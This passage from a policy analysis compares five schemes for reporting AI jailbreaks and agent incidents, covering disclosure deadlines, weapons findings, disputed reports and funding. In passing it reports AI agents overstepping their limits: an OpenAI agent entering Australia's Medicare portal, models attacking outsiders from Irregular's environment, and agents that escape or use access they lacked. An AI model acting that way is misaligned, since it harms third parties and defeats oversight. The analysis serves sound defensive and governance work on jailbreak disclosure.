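- a preliminary public report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints;
- an update on repairs within 90 days.

OpenAI had documented its agent's entry into the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August. A deadline four business days later would have fallen on 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The deadline for a public report would have had less effect, because a company with cautious lawyers could probably rely on its exceptions.

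SAFE's working group would look for repeated failures and recommend controls, but nobody would have to adopt them. The draft gives members no safe harbour. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the scheme follows NASA's reporting system, and compared the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder. This confuses two systems, because flight recorders serve the NTSB's compulsory accident investigations, while NASA relies on voluntary reports. SAFE would ask companies for the kind of evidence the NTSB collects, without the NTSB's legal powers or the leniency that encourages pilots to report to NASA.

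Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that the Open Secure AI Alliance's members did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Models from all four developers attacked outsiders from Irregular's environment, so the companies with the most to report had not agreed to report it. Asked about OpenAI, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies. In early September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a draft open for comment.

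### The industry agreement and the federal clearinghouse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Only members can take part, and each company decides what to share and how to act on what it receives. The Forum argues that such sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. This is a good reason for confidentiality, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the agreement works. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked the members to publish how much they use it.

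The US executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The Treasury secretary leads it, and AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. It coordinates the search for vulnerabilities, checks them and helps distribute repairs. Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 would have only partly fitted this remit, which covers the bugs that the model found but not the jailbreak itself.

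The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. It passes confirmed flaws to software makers through VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle can't order repairs. At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much, though some expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to repair first.

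A separate federal process for incidents with AI models is still being developed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November Emil Michael described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. The task force also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that exchange information about digital threats, was due to expire in December.

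### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a body to handle reports of jailbreaks. Users and researchers could submit findings year-round after an identity check. Staff would grade each finding against a rubric that all the leading developers had helped write, and outside specialists would check any dangerous answers from the models. The body would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish.

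Participating developers would pay the researcher a bounty. The body would publish the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model and how long the fixes took. It would also help developers share defences, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.

This is the only one of the five schemes with a judge for jailbreaks, and it is still a proposal. Gleave has relevant experience but also a stake in the proposal, because FAR.AI already tests models for developers and governments and might do the clearinghouse's specialist work.

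| | FLARE-AI | SAFE | Frontier Model Forum | Gold Eagle | Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone | Members, including researchers | Member companies | AI developers, software and infrastructure companies, agencies | Users and researchers who pass an identity check |
| Who receives the report | Organisations the reporter chooses | SAFE, with warnings to those affected | Other members | Federal agencies, then software makers | A new independent body |
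| Who judges it | Each recipient | SAFE's working group | Each member | Federal agencies | The body and outside specialists |
| Who must act | Nobody | Members must report and give updates | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, but slow fixes show in the statistics |
| Reporter's protection | Anonymity | Confidentiality, but no safe harbour | Terms of the members' agreement | Still uncertain | An NDA that allows later publication |
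| Who pays or hosts | University researchers and partners | Linux Foundation hosts the alliance | Member companies | Federal government | Developers fund the bounties |
| Latest known status | Demonstration, July 2026 | Draft, September 2026 | Active since March 2025; use unknown | Running since July 2026 | Proposal, August 2026 |

### A jailbreak that works on several models

If a researcher found a jailbreak that got hacking help from Claude, GPT, Gemini and an open-weight model such as Kimi, FLARE-AI would let her report it to all four developers at once, provided its links to them worked. She would have to know or guess which models the jailbreak affected. Each developer would then rate and fix it on its own schedule, and nobody would tell her when she could safely publish.

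If Anthropic heard about the jailbreak first, it could share the method with the other Forum members, but the agreement would not cover every developer of open-weight models. SAFE would have nothing to record until somebody used the jailbreak against a real target, and Gold Eagle deals with software flaws.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would handle this case best, since it would notify everyone together. It would need each developer's permission to test the method on its models, because ordinary usage rules often forbid such tests. It probably wouldn't need the developers to release their fixes on the same day, as companies did after Dan Kaminsky's discovery in 2008. Unlike a published software repair, a change to a closed model's classifier doesn't reveal to attackers what was wrong, so Anthropic could release its fix on Monday and Google on Thursday with little added risk.

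Only publication would have to wait for the slowest developer. With Kimi, the wait might never end, because people could keep running old copies. The clearinghouse would need a rule for this, such as publishing that the jailbreak exists but withholding the method.

### A weapons finding too dangerous to circulate

If the jailbreak produces reliable instructions for a chemical weapon, FLARE-AI could make things worse, because a careless reporter might send the full text to a long list of recipients, some of which publish what they receive. Longpre and his colleagues gave child sexual abuse material a separate route, and a similar question about weapons would be an easy improvement. The form could then remove public databases from the list and warn the reporter to leave out the model's answers.

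People who need to know about a weapons jailbreak need different information depending on their role. A developer needs the method to reproduce the problem and block it. One or two chemists are enough to rate the danger, and they need to see an answer the jailbreak produced. Other developers need the method only if their models are vulnerable, and the clearinghouse can test for that itself. Governments mostly need to know that the finding is real and how long the fix will take.

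Barton-Cooper and Gleave would put full prompts and harmful answers under an NDA while allowing researchers to describe their work in general terms. Splitting up the material as well would mean that no single email or file contained everything a terrorist wanted. Their clearinghouse would notify affected developers and governments together, which is sensible for most jailbreaks. For the worst ones, the staff would need discretion to tell a smaller group first, but a developer left out of that group would have good reason to suspect favouritism.

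### A finding the developer disputes

A developer may reply that the answers are harmless, that the technique isn't a jailbreak, or that its staff can't reproduce it. Under FLARE-AI, a researcher who disagrees could send the same report to CERT/CC, which may decline it. SAFE would focus on learning from incidents without assigning blame, so it might be poorly suited to settling an argument about severity. Gold Eagle validates software flaws, which are usually easier to confirm because testers can show that an attack works.

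In June, a clearinghouse with its own testers could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and on weaker models, as Anthropic did later, and told the White House what it found. To be useful in such an emergency, it would have to answer within a day or two, so it would need staff on call and prearranged access to every leading model.

Neither side would have to accept the result. CERT/CC handles disputes by publishing the software maker's statement beside its own, and a clearinghouse could do the same for milder jailbreaks. For a dangerous one, it could publish only the rating, the date of the report and a note that the developer disagreed. That would alert customers and regulators without revealing how the jailbreak works.

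### What does not carry over from software

An ordinary software flaw usually works whenever the conditions are right, but a jailbreak may work only occasionally. If one succeeds once in every 100 attempts, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing. It takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer may therefore honestly say that it could not reproduce a report after 20 attempts, even though an attacker with an automated script can try often enough to succeed.

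A clearinghouse would have to state how often a method worked and on which version of the model. Developers told Longpre and his colleagues that they also need to know whether the person used a website, the API or another company's product, but most reporting forms only have a field for the model's name. A report can also become wrong overnight if the developer changes its classifiers.

In software security, a flaw is marked as fixed when a repair is available, but jailbreak fixes vary in how well they work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. Blocking one of these jailbreaks is little evidence that the others are blocked. A clearinghouse would have to retest each reported jailbreak with variations and publish the success rate before and after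 the fix, along with some measure of how many legitimate requests the new filter blocks. Otherwise developers could improve their time-to-fix figures by blocking only the exact wording reported.

OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to security flaws in its products, but not to jailbreaks. Without a shared number, two developers may not realise that they are discussing the same technique. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs says that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. He expects near misses to be SAFE's most valuable reports, because other companies running similar agents can learn from failed attempts that would otherwise not be made public.

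The largest difference from software is that fixing a model does not protect people from someone who has already obtained dangerous instructions. A software coordinator can close a case once customers have the repair, because the repair protects them. For a weapons jailbreak, a clearinghouse should also ask the developer and any cloud hosts to search whatever records they keep for earlier uses of the method, and to tell the police if they find any.

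### A store of dangerous methods

A body that collected the best jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. Longpre and his colleagues acknowledge that central collections of unrepaired flaws create this risk, so FLARE-AI's decision not to keep reports has an advantage here. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal carries more of the risk, because its shared training data would put many working methods in one place. They cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains members to jailbreak models.

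The danger would remain if nobody collected the reports, since researchers who can't find a trusted recipient may post their methods on X or sell them. Anthropic has warned that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could encourage a black market. Developers already hold such collections, but a clearinghouse would hold every developer's at once, so it should store as little as possible. It could delete the dangerous answers once specialists had rated them and, after a fix, leave the methods only with the affected developers.

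Old jailbreaks sometimes work on new models, and a clearinghouse that had deleted its copies couldn't test for this. Developers could run the tests and report the results, but that would return part of the judging to them. For hacking jailbreaks, losing the ability to test seems worse than the risk of keeping a well-protected archive. For jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons, deletion seems the better choice.

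### Capture by funders

Whoever pays for a clearinghouse may influence it. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, the developers whose models are graded would help write the rubric and pay the bounties. A company that disliked its grades could threaten to leave. SAFE's draft would prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings, but vendors can still share an interest. Weatherford told Tech.eu that Nvidia was trying "to get ahead of the conversation" about regulation, which is a legitimate aim for a company but a poor one for a neutral judge.

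Public funding alone would not make a clearinghouse stable and independent. The CVE programme nearly lost its only federal contract in 2025, and a government that funds the clearinghouse might press it to be lenient with favoured domestic companies or harsh with a company the government dislikes.

Mixed funding would be safer. Developers could commit for several years to a fixed annual fee based on their revenue, so that no company's payment depended on a particular grade. Governments and foundations could cover the rest. The railway reporting scheme that NASA runs costs about $3 million a year, and a clearinghouse with weapons specialists and secure computers would almost certainly cost more. The cost would still be small beside what the leading developers spend, so it is a weak reason for them to refuse.

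### No power to compel

None of the five schemes can make a developer change its model. SAFE's reporting rules would bind only companies that chose to join. A clearinghouse could keep good records of warnings that nobody acts on, as the FAA did before the 2025 collision over the Potomac.

CERT/CC has no legal power, but it can speed up repairs by threatening to publish the flaw. With a weapons jailbreak, the clearinghouse could publish only how long the developer is taking to fix it. That might be enough to pressure a company that sells to banks and hospitals, whose security staff would read the statistics. It would have little effect on a developer that has no such customers or has already released its weights.

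Legislators could fill part of the gap without giving the clearinghouse any powers. They could require a developer to respond to a serious finding by a fixed date, with a fix or its reasons for doing nothing, and let the clearinghouse pass unanswered cases to a regulator. The usual objection is that people who report problems stop trusting a body that works closely with a regulator, which is why the FAA handed its reporting system to NASA.

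That objection is stronger for companies reporting their own incidents than for researchers reporting flaws in other people's models. Such a researcher has nothing to confess, except perhaps breaking the model's terms of service, and will usually welcome a regulator's attention to a company that ignores her. A company that reports its own escaped agent has a lot to lose, as the Forum's warning about penalties and lawsuits suggests. Putting both kinds of report in one office would either frighten the companies or leave the researchers without help. Two bodies would make more sense. One would receive reports of jailbreaks from outsiders and could refer ignored cases to a regulator. The other would receive incident reports from companies and offer them limited legal protection. SAFE could become the second if the law gave its members that protection and the leading developers joined.
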